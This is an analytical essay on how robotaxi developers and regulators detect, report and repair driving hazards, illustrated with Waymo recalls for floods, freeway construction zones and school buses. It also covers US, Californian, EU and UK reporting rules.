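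Handing control to someone on the spot makes use of that person's view of the whole scene. San Francisco's firefighters first try to direct a car with hand signals, then speak to its company through the car's external speaker. If remote staff cannot move the car, the company may release it so that a firefighter can drive it away. Every step takes the firefighter away from the emergency. The city warns in SFMTA's *Opening Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) that if a vehicle has no human controls, police and firefighters can move it only by towing.

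The car also has to recognize who has the authority to direct it and what their gestures mean. On 6 November 2026, a Waymo tried to drive around police cars that were slowing traffic on a Bay Area freeway so that officers could clear debris. It stayed back only after officers blocked its path, according to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*.

Retreating demands the most knowledge. The car must identify which way the danger is moving and find a road in the other direction that is clear of pedestrians and stationary vehicles. A false alarm could make it reverse into somebody. Even so, developers should probably tolerate quite a few false alarms. Suppose, using invented figures, that an unnecessary retreat kills somebody once in 10,000 times, while staying in front of a real wave kills somebody half the time and retreating from one always succeeds. Retreat is then the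 better choice whenever the chance that the wave is real exceeds about 1 in 5,000. On a crowded pavement or a busy road, an unnecessary retreat would be more dangerous, so the threshold would be much higher.

On city streets, there is enough evidence to reject stopping indefinitely in a live lane as the default for a large fleet. Most of the stops on 20 December ended without anyone having to fetch the car, but the few others blocked an ambulance and two fire crews. A better default would be to wait briefly for an answer, then leave the junction slowly and park, unless the car may have hit somebody. The company should also withdraw cars as soon as its remote staff become overloaded. No published trial has compared this policy with the current one, but each part of it addresses a failure that has already happened.

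### A hazard that moves towards the car

Neither the San Francisco outage nor the stoppage in Wuhan involved danger approaching a stationary car, so they are weak evidence about whether a robotaxi would escape a tsunami. They do give reason to doubt that remote staff could be relied on to decide whether a car should flee.

In the reversing example, a car that waits 10 seconds for an answer loses as much ground as one that takes 10 seconds to turn, and only just escapes. Remote staff might answer in time on a quiet day, if they recognised the wave immediately and the car accepted their advice. But a wave that reached many cars at once would tend to create a queue like the invented one, and after an eight-minute wait the answer would come far too late.

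Driving away slowly would hardly help, because the wave would reach a car moving at 2 metres per second only about four seconds later than a stationary one. Pulling over to the kerb would not help if both sides of the road were about to flood.

The passengers may see the danger before any remote operator does. Waymo tells riders in a car that cannot proceed to stay seated with their seatbelts fastened, but allows them to leave if they judge it best. Staying seated is sensible beside moving traffic, but it is bad advice when a tsunami is approaching, because a rider might survive by running up a nearby staircase.

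A car therefore needs its own rule for when to abandon a stop, and the rule has to work without a reply from anyone. Developers could test part of this rule without water. They could drive a soft obstacle as wide as the road at a stationary car on a closed course and see whether the car moves away before the obstacle reaches it.

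## How reports from the road reach designers and who must act on them

A rule for when a stopped car should move out of danger will sometimes be wrong, and its designers may find this out only after the cars are in service. Under ISO 21448, as Reichenbächer and colleagues explain, developers may have to reconsider their risk assessment after release if they discover a new hazard, or if an assumption about traffic rules or the surroundings no longer holds. This depends on news of the event reaching someone who can act on it.

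### One flooded underpass, from the road to the repair

Suppose a robotaxi drives under a railway bridge at dusk after a storm, where still water 25 centimetres deep covers the road and reflects the sky. The software classifies the water as wet asphalt, so the car drives through at 40 km/h and continues its trip. By the earlier watertight-box estimate, another 12 centimetres of water would have floated the car.

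The company can learn from this only if it has a recording. Production cars cannot keep or transmit everything, because they have limited storage and bandwidth and the recordings contain personal data. Reichenbächer and colleagues list the standard's examples of what an onboard monitor can capture: emergency reactions by the system, unexpected takeovers by the driver, and events that lead to a minimal risk condition. A robotaxi has no driver to take over, and this one neither braked hard nor stopped, so a monitor with only those triggers would save nothing. Reichenbächer and colleagues' own method, which reduces a drive to equations for the movements of nearby vehicles, would leave out the water.

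If a passer-by filmed the car, someone at the company would have to come across the video, identify the car and retrieve its sensor data before the car overwrote it.

Next, an employee has to recognise the event as new. If the employee files it under "rain, no incident", nobody will look at it again. Engineers then have to find the right cause. If they blame the map, they may mark this underpass as prone to flooding and leave the cars just as likely to enter another flooded underpass.

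Once designers suspect the reflection, they add the scenario to their simulator and vary the depth of the water, the light and the slope of the road. They should check that the old software fails the new test. If it passes, the simulated water probably lacks whatever caused the real car's error, and a pass by the repaired software would be little evidence that the repair works.

The engineers also have to run the repaired software on old scenarios, including ordinary rain. Suppose the new version mistakes one wet street in 10,000 for a flood. A fleet that crosses 500,000 wet streets on a stormy day would make 50 needless stops, some of which could block ambulances.

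A company that owns its cars can install the update itself. Private owners might put it off, so California requires manufacturers to keep privately owned driverless cars off public roads until they have the latest validated updates, according to the California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*. Somebody then has to check whether the updated cars still drive into water.

A case can be lost at any of these steps. Suppose the company must record the event, recognise it, find the cause, build a realistic test, make a sound repair and update the fleet, with a 90 per cent chance of success at each step. About 53 per cent of surprises would lead to a repair. If the cars record only 20 per cent of surprises, because most do not trigger a recording, the share repaired falls to about 12 per cent. Perfecting all the later steps would raise that share only to 20 per cent, so such a company should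 first improve what its cars record.

### Safety performance indicators

A safety case contains claims such as "the car stops before it reaches deep water". Developers check such a claim while the cars are in service by using a safety performance indicator, which is a measurement with a threshold. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim or an assumption behind it has failed, and the company has to repair the car, restrict its use or change the safety case. Koopman helped to write UL 4600, a voluntary safety standard for driverless products, which calls for such indicators but lets the developer choose the numbers.

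For the underpass, suppose the safety case claims that cars enter water deeper than 15 centimetres no more than once in 10 million miles. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week should then average at most 0.4 entries a week. If entries are independent, the chance of three or more in a week at that rate is

1 − exp(−0.4) × (1 + 0.4 + 0.4²/2) ≈ 0.8 per cent.

The company could set its threshold at three entries into deep water in a week. If cars enter deep water exactly as often as the safety case allows, a false alarm would occur about once every two and a half years. If they enter it ten times as often, the fleet has about a 76 per cent chance of reaching the threshold in any week. The company would then stop service wherever there is a flood warning or heavy rain until engineers had found and corrected the fault. Engineers should still examine every entry, since even one could drown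 a passenger.

One storm can catch several cars in floodwater, so flood incidents are not really independent and the threshold is easier to cross by chance. But a storm that catches three cars is a good reason to withdraw the fleet anyway.

The count must not rely on the cameras and lidar that missed the water, because it would then stay at zero. A moisture sensor on the car's underside could provide a separate check if it can distinguish standing water from spray.

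Engineers can also look for warning signs before a car floods. At 40 km/h, a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 3 metres per second squared needs about 26 metres to stop. Engineers could count how often a car first recognises deep water from less than 26 metres away, even when it was driving slowly enough to stop in time. Safety engineers call this count a leading indicator because it can reveal a problem before it causes harm, whereas a count of flooded cars is a lagging indicator.

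*Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) summarises a seminar where researchers and industry engineers saw a clear need for real-time measurements after release. It adds that companies update their software quickly, while evaluating a safety case has traditionally been slow and largely manual. Automating some of this work could help, but safety cases have no standard structure for tools to work on. Until that changes, a company could install new software while its safety case still describes the old version.

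A more basic limit is that engineers can attach an indicator only to a claim somebody has written down, so a developer who never thought of tsunamis would have no indicator for them. Broad measurements can partly make up for this. For example, a car could compare its movement over the ground with the movement its wheels should produce. A large difference might mean ice, mud, floating or a push from another vehicle, and the car could save the recording even if its software had no category for the event.

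### What companies must report by law

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) is the main American rule on reporting crashes involving automated cars. It took effect on 16 June 2025. The table compares it with other rules.

| Rules | What the company must report | Must it report a near miss without a crash? |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Standing General Order | Serious crashes within five days, and many lesser ones monthly | No |
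| United States, recall law | Safety defects, whether or not they have caused a crash | Only if the company decides that it reveals a safety defect |
| California, passenger service | Crashes, defects, immobilised cars, system failures and mileage | Not routinely, but it must answer if the state asks |
| United Nations Regulation 157, automated lane-keeping | Critical incidents | Yes, if it reveals a critical safety gap |
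| European Union Regulation 2022/1426, fully automated vehicles | Safety-critical events at short notice, others periodically | Yes, for example an emergency manoeuvre that avoided a collision |
| United Kingdom, Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Whatever information ministers require under the Act | It depends on those requirements |

The American order defines a crash as a physical impact with another road user or with property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. The drive through the underpass would not count as a crash, and neither would a car's narrow escape from a tsunami, even if other developers could learn a lot from it.

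A car can count as involved in a crash without touching anything, for example if its sudden stop allegedly made two other vehicles collide. The crash must be reported only if the automated system was on during it or at some point in the 30 seconds before. The five-day deadline applies if somebody dies or goes to hospital, a vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist, an airbag goes off, or a vehicle needs towing. The five days start when the company learns of the crash, even if it learns from a news report it has not checked. A company that fails to report can face a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

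Until June 2025, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA explains in *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* that its staff often did not follow up for several days, and that most companies contacted it directly about particularly noteworthy crashes. It estimates that the amended order takes companies 19,208 hours of work a year, down from 31,319. The four extra days probably matter little for rare hazards, since finding and repairing the cause takes far longer. The absence of near misses from the reports matters more, because a fleet may have many close calls before anybody gets hurt.

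NHTSA can still consider events that did not involve a crash and open a defect investigation. Recall law does not require a crash either. A manufacturer that decides its cars have a safety defect must notify the agency within five working days and repair them free of charge. But the company usually makes that decision before the agency does, and it might reasonably conclude that one car getting wet was bad luck rather than a defect.

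California's rules give officials more ways to learn about an event like the one at the underpass. A police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a notice of noncompliance, which the company must pass on to the California DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. The DMV can also question a company about a credible report from the public or on a publicly accessible platform. It can ask the company to report every incident of the same type, the software version and the steps taken to prevent a repeat. A passer-by's video could therefore start an official inquiry even if there was no crash.

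The same rules require a company applying for a permit to submit data on braking events from the previous 12 months, but they do not require braking data in the regular reports on cars already in passenger service. Hard braking is a crude sign of danger, since a car may brake hard for a plastic bag, but reporting it would still give the state some record of close calls.

If the department believes that a fleet poses an imminent hazard, it can restrict the permit at once, for example by requiring a person on board. The company can ask for a hearing, which the department must arrange within 21 days, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime. The department lifts it when the company submits data showing that it has fixed the problem. In November 2026 the department restricted Waymo over incidents that involved no collision, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis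 from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

The European and United Nations rules come closest to collecting near misses, but even they might not cover the underpass case, because the car made no emergency manoeuvre and the company did not know that anything had gone wrong. A legal duty to report does not help if the car recorded nothing. Regulators could deal with this by requiring companies to monitor certain assumptions, such as those about how often cars enter deep water, and to report whenever a safety performance indicator crosses its threshold.

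### Whether one company's surprise reaches the others

Suppose five companies with equal fleets would each encounter a certain hazard about once in five years. If none of them tells the others, each has to discover the danger for itself. If the first to encounter it warns the rest in time and their repairs work, the other four can avoid being caught unprepared.

Federal crash reports only partly help designers learn from other companies' crashes. NHTSA publishes most of what companies submit, but a company may claim confidentiality for the software version, whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and the written account of what happened. A competitor might learn that a robotaxi hit a barrier but not that its software had classified water as road. NHTSA can reject these claims, and it tells companies to keep them narrow.

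Aviation had a similar problem. In 1974 a United Airlines crew misunderstood an approach instruction near Washington and narrowly missed a mountain. The airline warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

The United States set up its Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, controllers and others send confidential reports of unsafe events to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes the senders' names and publishes warnings. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation, but not if it involved an accident or a crime.

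A robotaxi has no pilot to report a close call, so a similar system for driverless cars would rely on remote assistants, test operators and engineers. They could report events that their employer had misclassified or did not want to discuss, but they could report the underpass only if the car had saved some evidence of it.

Aviation also separates the investigation of accidents from punishment. The NTSB, which investigated the crash in Tempe, looks for causes and makes recommendations but cannot order a recall. It investigates most air accidents but only a small selection of road crashes. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act provides for inspectors who would investigate incidents involving automated vehicles to reduce future risk, not to assign blame. The British government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

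Car companies have commercial reasons to keep their discoveries private. A recording of a rare event costs money to obtain and can help train better software. Troubitsyna and colleagues report that the industry tends to treat training data as a competitive advantage. Companies also have legal reasons, because a written warning about flooded underpasses could help an injured passenger prove that the company knew of the danger.

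A reader of Hollander's 2016 post on Foretellix argued that sharing scenarios would be a company's best legal defence if a car crashed despite its efforts. A shared scenario would be evidence of care if the company then made a repair, but evidence against the company if it ignored the scenario for a year.

Hollander answers the commercial objection by saying that companies could share tests and compete on how cheaply they pass them. This works well for the underpass, because a useful description needs the depth of the water, the light and the slope of the road, but nothing about the software that failed. The company could even keep the original recording private.

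A description of a scenario can leave out a detail that matters to another company's car. A reflection that causes errors in one company's cameras may not affect another's radar, but ripples in the water might. Companies that receive a scenario wouldn't have to discover it themselves, but they would still have to test variations of it with their own sensors.

The United States may require companies to share data. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) reports that transport secretary Sean Duffy asked Congress in July for mandatory safety management systems and national data-sharing initiatives. The quoted parts of his letter do not specify whether companies would share data on near misses or only on crashes.

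### Whether companies must prove their readiness for disasters

After the San Francisco outage, Koopman said in a Reuters report carried by the Cyprus Mail that regulators would be "derelict" if they did not require "some sort of proof that the earthquake scenario will be handled properly". He argues that an earthquake can cut power, damage roads and break communications at the same time, so a company that fails to handle an outage alone has given people reason to doubt that it can handle an earthquake.

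Cummings wants the federal government to regulate remote operations and make sure companies have backup staff or systems for a catastrophic failure. Both she and Koopman said companies should need further permits once their fleets exceed a certain size. The overloaded remote assistance queue described earlier supports this.

California has no such trigger. The DMV's rules require a new application if a company wants to operate in a new area or at different hours, use another type of road or vehicle, or raise its top speed by more than 15 miles per hour, but not if it wants to enlarge its fleet. A company could therefore run ten times as many cars without giving the state new evidence about its remote staff, although the DMV could restrict its fleet after a problem. The rules also do not require a company to demonstrate on the road what its cars do when communications fail.

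Waymo answered the criticism by citing its changes to the confirmation checks and to the information its cars have about power outages. This is a good answer about blackouts, but it does not address how the cars would behave after an earthquake or whether Waymo should have to prove it.

A stronger objection to Koopman's demand is that nobody can prove how a fleet will respond to an earthquake that has not happened. A regulator who insisted on complete proof would keep every robotaxi off the road, and any lives the cars would have saved in ordinary traffic would be lost. Companies could also prepare for the earthquake in the test and still fail in a different one.

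Federal regulators have so far relied on requests, guidance and plans for standards. In July 2026 NHTSA gave developers until the end of the month to submit solutions for cars that got in the way of emergency crews. The agency said that these failures were not rare edge cases, but it did not outline specific penalties, according to RTTNews' *U.S. Auto Safety Agency Orders Autonomous Vehicle Developers To Address Emergency Response* (2026). Mondaq reports that NHTSA later opened a public docket for new guidance on subjects including remote assistance. Guidance does not bind companies, so it falls short of what Cummings wants. A bill introduced in Congress would require emergency hotlines and enforceable performance standards.

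NHTSA also plans to define "behavioral competencies" for driverless cars and tests to measure them. Stillman, in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior*, reports that the agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, wants objective standards so that a manufacturer can know "with certainty" whether a vehicle meets them. The agency is funding a three-year, $5 million consortium to gather data for such standards, according to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026). Certainty helps a company decide when a car is ready, but any fixed set of tests could still omit an important scenario.

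NHTSA has tried a more gradual approach with Zoox. In July 2026 it allowed the company to deploy robotaxis that do not meet some rules written for ordinary cars, on condition that the agency can issue operational authorisations and expand them as the technology matures. Hunton calls this a meaningful departure from the usual strict standards. Regulators could similarly require new evidence before each increase in fleet size.

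Koopman's demand is reasonable if "proof" means demonstrating specific abilities that a fleet would need in many disasters. A regulator could have a company send its remote staff as many simulated requests as the whole fleet might make in an earthquake. It could also cut the connection to cars at random places and check whether the cars get out of the way. If they did so in all of 299 independent trials, the regulator could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 car in 100 would fail under the same conditions.

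For a fleet of 1,000, that would still allow about ten stranded cars, and a real earthquake could be worse than the trials. The company would also need a plan for removing cars that block the road. But trials like these could have exposed the shortage of remote staff in San Francisco before the outage did, and they would not require anyone to predict the next disaster in detail.

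## Whether known gaps stay closed after a recall

Several hazards have caused trouble again since 2016, in some cases after the company had announced a repair. Templeton and Hollander had expected developers to learn from any situation their cars failed to handle.

### Two Teslas under crossing trailers

The fatal crash that Hollander discussed in his Foretellix post happened near Williston, Florida, on 7 May 2016. A lorry turned left across a divided highway, and a Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove under its trailer without braking, killing the Tesla's driver. The driver of a Tesla Model 3 on Autopilot died the same way in Delray Beach, Florida, on 1 March 2019, when a lorry pulled out across a highway and the car drove under its trailer without braking.

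The NTSB reached similar conclusions about both crashes. The lorry drivers had failed to give way. The Tesla drivers, who were responsible for supervising Autopilot, had relied on it too much and were not paying attention. Autopilot's design had allowed this. After the Williston crash, the board recommended that carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. It later found that Tesla's failure to do this had contributed to the death in Delray Beach.

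NHTSA had closed its own investigation of the Williston crash in January 2017 without finding a defect. It considered braking for crossing traffic beyond what such systems could be expected to do. There was therefore no recall, and Tesla continued to rely on the driver to notice a crossing lorry. The two crashes show that a gap can stay open for years when a company treats it as the driver's responsibility. They are weaker evidence of whether repairs last, since nobody had ordered one.

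### Three Waymo recalls

Waymo's robotaxis are a better test because the company owns every car and can't blame a failure on a human driver. The table shows a timeline of three recalls, based on Waymo's reports to NHTSA, and of later events, based on other sources.

| | Flooded roads | Freeway construction zones | Stopped school buses |
|---|---|---|---|
| First event in the recall report | 20 April 2026, San Antonio | 11 April 2026, Phoenix | 22 September 2025 |
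| Recall | 26E026, 3,791 vehicles, May 2026 | 26E035, 3,871 vehicles, June 2026 | 25E084, 3,067 vehicles, December 2025 |
| Interim measure | Limits on driving where and when floods are likely, from 20 April | Freeway restrictions in April and again in May | None listed |
| Final remedy | In development in May; apparently none announced by the end of November | New software, 16 to 29 June | New software, 5 to 17 November 2025 |
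| Recurrence | Atlanta in May; possibly San Francisco in November | Bay Area on 18 May, after the first measures; US 101 on 5 November, after the new software | Austin, from 1 December 2025 to at least 25 March 2026 |

### Floods in San Antonio, Atlanta and San Francisco

In April 2026, before the event that led to the recall, an empty Waymo car became stranded in floodwater near McCullough Avenue in San Antonio, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026). The chronology in the recall report starts later, on 20 April, when the city's airport had 4.42 inches of rain. FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars* reports that two flash flood warnings were in effect in the area that day.

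The empty Waymo that ended up in a creek had reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

Waymo imposed further limits the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads when and where those roads might flood. This narrowed the operational design domain but did not change what a car would do if it reached deep water anyway. On 11 May, NHTSA asked the company for an amended report describing the final remedy, in its letter *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). Neither the report nor a final remedy appears to have become public by the end of November, although Waymo could have changed the software without announcing it.

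The limits would probably have prevented the accident of 20 April, since official warnings were already in effect. A month later, streets in Atlanta flooded before the National Weather Service had issued a flash flood advisory. AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) reports that a 20-minute commute took Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for the newspaper, two and a half hours. Her Waymo tried to pull over and got stuck in a flooded church car park, and an employee had to reverse it out remotely. About 15 minutes later, it drove into a flooded road at normal speed and stopped for several minutes. It then took the right-hand lane under a bridge and got stuck, although other cars were getting through shallower water on the left.

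These three errors were different, and none clearly matches the defect in the recall report, in which a car detects deep water on a fast road and slows without stopping. In the car park, a manoeuvre meant to make the car safe took it into the water. On the flooded road, the car's normal speed suggests that it had not recognised the water. Under the bridge, the car picked the wrong lane. Even if engineers had made every car stop when it detected deep water on a fast road, Knudsen's journey might have been the same.

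Weather-based restrictions also cannot help with floods that have other causes. The newspaper asked Waymo how a car would respond to water from a burst main, and the company did not answer.

The strandings in San Francisco on 18 November are harder to interpret. Infobae reported that one car stopped at Oak and Cole Streets in the lane with the least water, blocking traffic, and another broke down on a flooded stretch of Bayshore Boulevard. Engadget said the cars seemed "unable (or unwilling)" to drive through water. Some may therefore have had the opposite fault from the car in San Antonio, stopping for water they could have crossed.

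SFist's *Glitch Allows Waymos to Enter Flooded Roads, Prompting Probe, Voluntary Recall* (2026) reports that earlier versions of Waymo's system sometimes stopped in traffic for small puddles. SFist guesses that Waymo overcompensated when it designed later versions to slow down without necessarily stopping. Whether or not that is right, engineers have to balance the risk of stopping for harmless puddles against the risk of driving into floods.

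Suppose a car's estimates of water depth have a standard error of 10 centimetres and the car stops whenever the estimate exceeds 15 centimetres. It will stop for about 16 per cent of puddles 5 centimetres deep and drive into about 7 per cent of floods 30 centimetres deep. Raising the limit to 20 centimetres swaps the two percentages, so the car blocks fewer streets but enters more floods. To reduce both errors, engineers would have to make the car measure depth more accurately, which takes longer than changing a limit.

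### Closed lanes on the freeway

The construction-zone recall covers at least 13 entries into closed areas. Six happened in Phoenix, one on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April, when cars drove past signs showing a ramp was closed. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it improved how the cars recognised and responded to closures, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

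On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo said the software had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The measures taken after Phoenix had addressed closures, but they did not stop cars from entering one that was marked differently.

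Elliot Slade was in a Waymo that drove through a construction zone that month. He told CBS News that he saw signs, lights and police in the distance, "and it sped up". Slade and his fiancée thought they were going to die, and police chased the car before it left the freeway.

Waymo then withdrew its cars from freeways in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami, according to SFist (2026). In its recall report of 17 June, Waymo promised better performance around construction zones but gave little detail. According to the revised report of 2 July, also published by NHTSA, the new software improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them priority over other freeway hazards, and slowed a car that might already be inside one. Waymo also changed its procedures so that staff could give more help to a car in a closed zone. It began to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

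On 5 November, three Waymos entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The California DMV responded on 11 November by barring the company from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. According to CBS News, the DMV said the latest incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action. The order stays in force until the company shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

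The DMV's other example shows how narrowly a repair can apply. The June software improved a car's response to emergency vehicles when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone. The update would not have helped the Waymo that tried to pass police on Interstate 280 on 6 November unless that car had detected a possible construction zone.

In response, Waymo suspended freeway service in every state and called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", Potter reports. Later in November, the company filed two more recalls, which covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). One was again for entering closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on the remedy, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. The other was for failing to follow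 hand signals from emergency responders, which had led to a collision involving an officer directing traffic. Waymo had already updated the software to address that fault.

Waymo described both recalls as "standard steps" in validating and refining its technology. A second closed-lane recall within six months suggests that the June repair was incomplete. The company does not appear to have explained publicly which condition on Route 101 caused the repair to fail.

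### School buses and a fault introduced by an update

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars usually stopped, but from September 2025 some set off again too early.

The cause was an interaction between two parts of the software, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo had already programmed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 then changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus could classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on to clear the road. Waymo says this behaviour appeared only with the August release, which most of the fleet received in mid-September.

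On this account, an update created the fault. The evidence comes from Waymo, which knows its software best but also has an interest in tracing the problem to one release that it has already replaced. When NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025, before it had received Waymo's explanation, it thought earlier incidents were likely because the fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week.

Waymo identified the first known event, on 22 September, through its own monitoring. Its engineers found the cause in October and installed a fix across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. Every affected car had the new software by the time the company decided on a recall in December. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions. It believed the fix had made its cars better than human drivers in such situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal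 school bus passing* (2025).

Whether violations continued after the repair depends partly on which date marks the repair. The Austin school district complained that five of its incidents happened after a 5 November letter in which Waymo said updates were in place, according to School Bus Fleet. But the update took until 17 November to reach every car, so some of the cars involved may still have had the old software. An incident on 1 December is better evidence, because every car had the update by then. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses in Texas* reports that the district said this incident showed the changes had not solved the problem.

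The incident on 12 January 2026 was different because a remote assistant gave a Waymo incorrect information. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the car stopped correctly and sent the assistant, who was in Michigan, a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus, four of them before the Waymo did, so Waymo's comparison with human drivers may be fair. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

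Another Waymo passed a school bus in Austin two days later. The NTSB has also added a 25 March incident to its investigation, according to Talk1370.

The repair seems to have slowed school bus incidents in Austin without stopping them, though the available counts are hard to compare. Topka's *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), an email from an NHTSA official to Waymo, puts the district's total at 19 as of 24 November, after roughly the first three months of the school year. The total had reached 23 by 23 January, according to Education Week (2026), an increase of four in two months that included the Christmas holiday.

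NHTSA, however, opened a formal query in November 2026 into whether the repair had worked, because "a majority of incidents" had occurred after it, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. If both counts are right, many of the later incidents must have happened after January, in other cities, or without the district recording them. Bot Mutiny, a site that reports AI failures, says in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) that the agency's filing marks the total as confidential. The query is not a finding that the repair failed, and the rate of incidents may have fallen even if most came after the repair, because that period was much longer.

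### Why a repair can miss the next case

These hazards were all known. Koopman and Wagner included flooding in their 2016 list, and Waymo's software already had ways of responding to deep water, closed lanes and school buses. The cars still failed, so listing more events would not have been enough to prevent this.

Without Waymo's test records, it is harder to tell whether the cars met scenarios Waymo hadn't tested or mishandled ones it had. The car in San Antonio detected the water, so if Waymo had tested deep floods on 40 mph roads, the car mishandled a known scenario. If Waymo had tested only shallow water or slower roads, the scenario was untested. The specification may also have been wrong. SFist's account suggests that the car was meant to slow but not necessarily stop, so it may have done exactly what was required.

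The school-bus fault shows that these labels can change with each release. A test that a car passed in July gave little information about the software it received in September. A test of the new release would also have had to keep the car waiting until the software classified the car as being in the way. If the test had ended as soon as the car stopped, it would have recorded a pass.

A recall report describes a defect with a particular cause, but the public sees only the outcome. Suppose a fleet passes stopped school buses 12 times a month. In eight cases the software wrongly determines that the car is blocking the bus, in three it fails to recognise the signals, and in one a remote assistant gives it a wrong answer. Completely fixing the first fault would still leave four incidents a month. The company could then truthfully report that it had removed the defect, even though the school district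 would still see cars passing its buses.

More generally, if a dangerous outcome occurs at a total rate *R*, the rate after a repair is

*R′* = *R* − *r* + *n*,

where *r* is the rate due to the cause that engineers removed and *n* is the rate due to any new fault that came with the update. Engineers can estimate *r* by replaying recorded incidents with the new software, but *n* may involve situations in which the old software never had trouble. In August 2025, *n* appears to have been large enough to produce a recall by itself.

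In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman thinks the December 2025 recall did not fully fix the problem. This is right if the problem is cars passing school buses, although Waymo may well have fixed the specific fault described in its report. Regulators could avoid the ambiguity by asking a company to track the harmful outcome after a recall, whatever causes it. For school buses, this would mean measuring the number of illegal passes per thousand encounters, including passes that followed bad advice from staff.

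Engineers can also search for variants before they declare a repair complete. After the Phoenix entries, they might have listed five ways to mark a closure: signs, cones, barrels, barriers and a parked lorry with a flashing arrow. Combining these with three places where the closure could begin, day or night, and wet or dry roads gives 60 tests, which would have included a lane marked by cones. Running them would cost little compared with withdrawing the fleet from every freeway.

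A company can impose restrictions within hours, while a software repair takes weeks, so Waymo was right to use them first. But restrictions leave a different kind of gap, because they work only if somebody can predict where the hazard will appear. That was possible in Phoenix, where the construction zones were planned in advance and a company could in principle have mapped them all, but it was not possible in the Atlanta flood.

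### Evidence that repairs can work

The recurrences have caused little physical harm so far. Both cars in the San Antonio floods were empty, nobody was hurt on Route 101, and Waymo's school-bus report lists no collisions. Luck played some part, since a car swept into a creek could have been carrying a passenger, as Knudsen's car in Atlanta was. The cars' other abilities may also have helped. Waymo says its system for detecting and avoiding people kept working when a car passed a school bus.

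Waymo can also update its whole fleet quickly. It took 12 days to install the school-bus repair and 13 days to install the construction-zone repair, and it applied the flood restrictions to every affected car on the day of the accident. But a fast update also spread the school-bus fault through the fleet in September 2025, so the value of fast updates depends on the tests done before them.

News reports also over-represent failed repairs, because a repair that works gives journalists nothing to report. In 2024 Waymo recalled its software after two robotaxis hit the same kind of obstacle, a truck under tow in Phoenix. It has also recalled cars over their response to poles and similar objects. Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) lists both recalls and does not report that either fault returned. This is weak evidence that the repairs held, but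 a reason not to assume that most of Waymo's repairs fail. The company's crash rate per million miles is also falling, according to a Los Angeles Times analysis of federal data.

A quiet period after a repair can be misleading when the fault was rare. Waymo's cars began using freeways in November 2025, and the recall report lists entries on three separate days in the following six months, or about one such day every two months. Just over four months passed between the return to freeways on 25 June and the entries on Route 101. If the repair had done nothing, the chance of such a long gap would have been about

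exp(−4.35/2) ≈ 0.11.

The quiet summer was therefore only modest evidence that the repair had worked, even before the entries in November. The calculation is rough because the amount of freeway driving changed and the report mentions other events without dating them.

The school-bus record is more encouraging. Waymo said in November 2026 that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. It had received 12 related to the fault in the seven weeks from 25 September to 14 November 2025. At that rate, it would have received about 34 more in the roughly 20 weeks of school between late March and early November. Even at a tenth of that rate, the chance of receiving none would be only about 3 per cent.

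This suggests a real improvement, if police and school districts kept looking for violations and issuing citations as they had before. The improvement became clear only several months after the November 2025 repair, so later changes to the software or to remote assistance may explain much of it. NHTSA could settle the matter by publishing monthly counts of incidents and of Waymo cars' encounters with stopped school buses.
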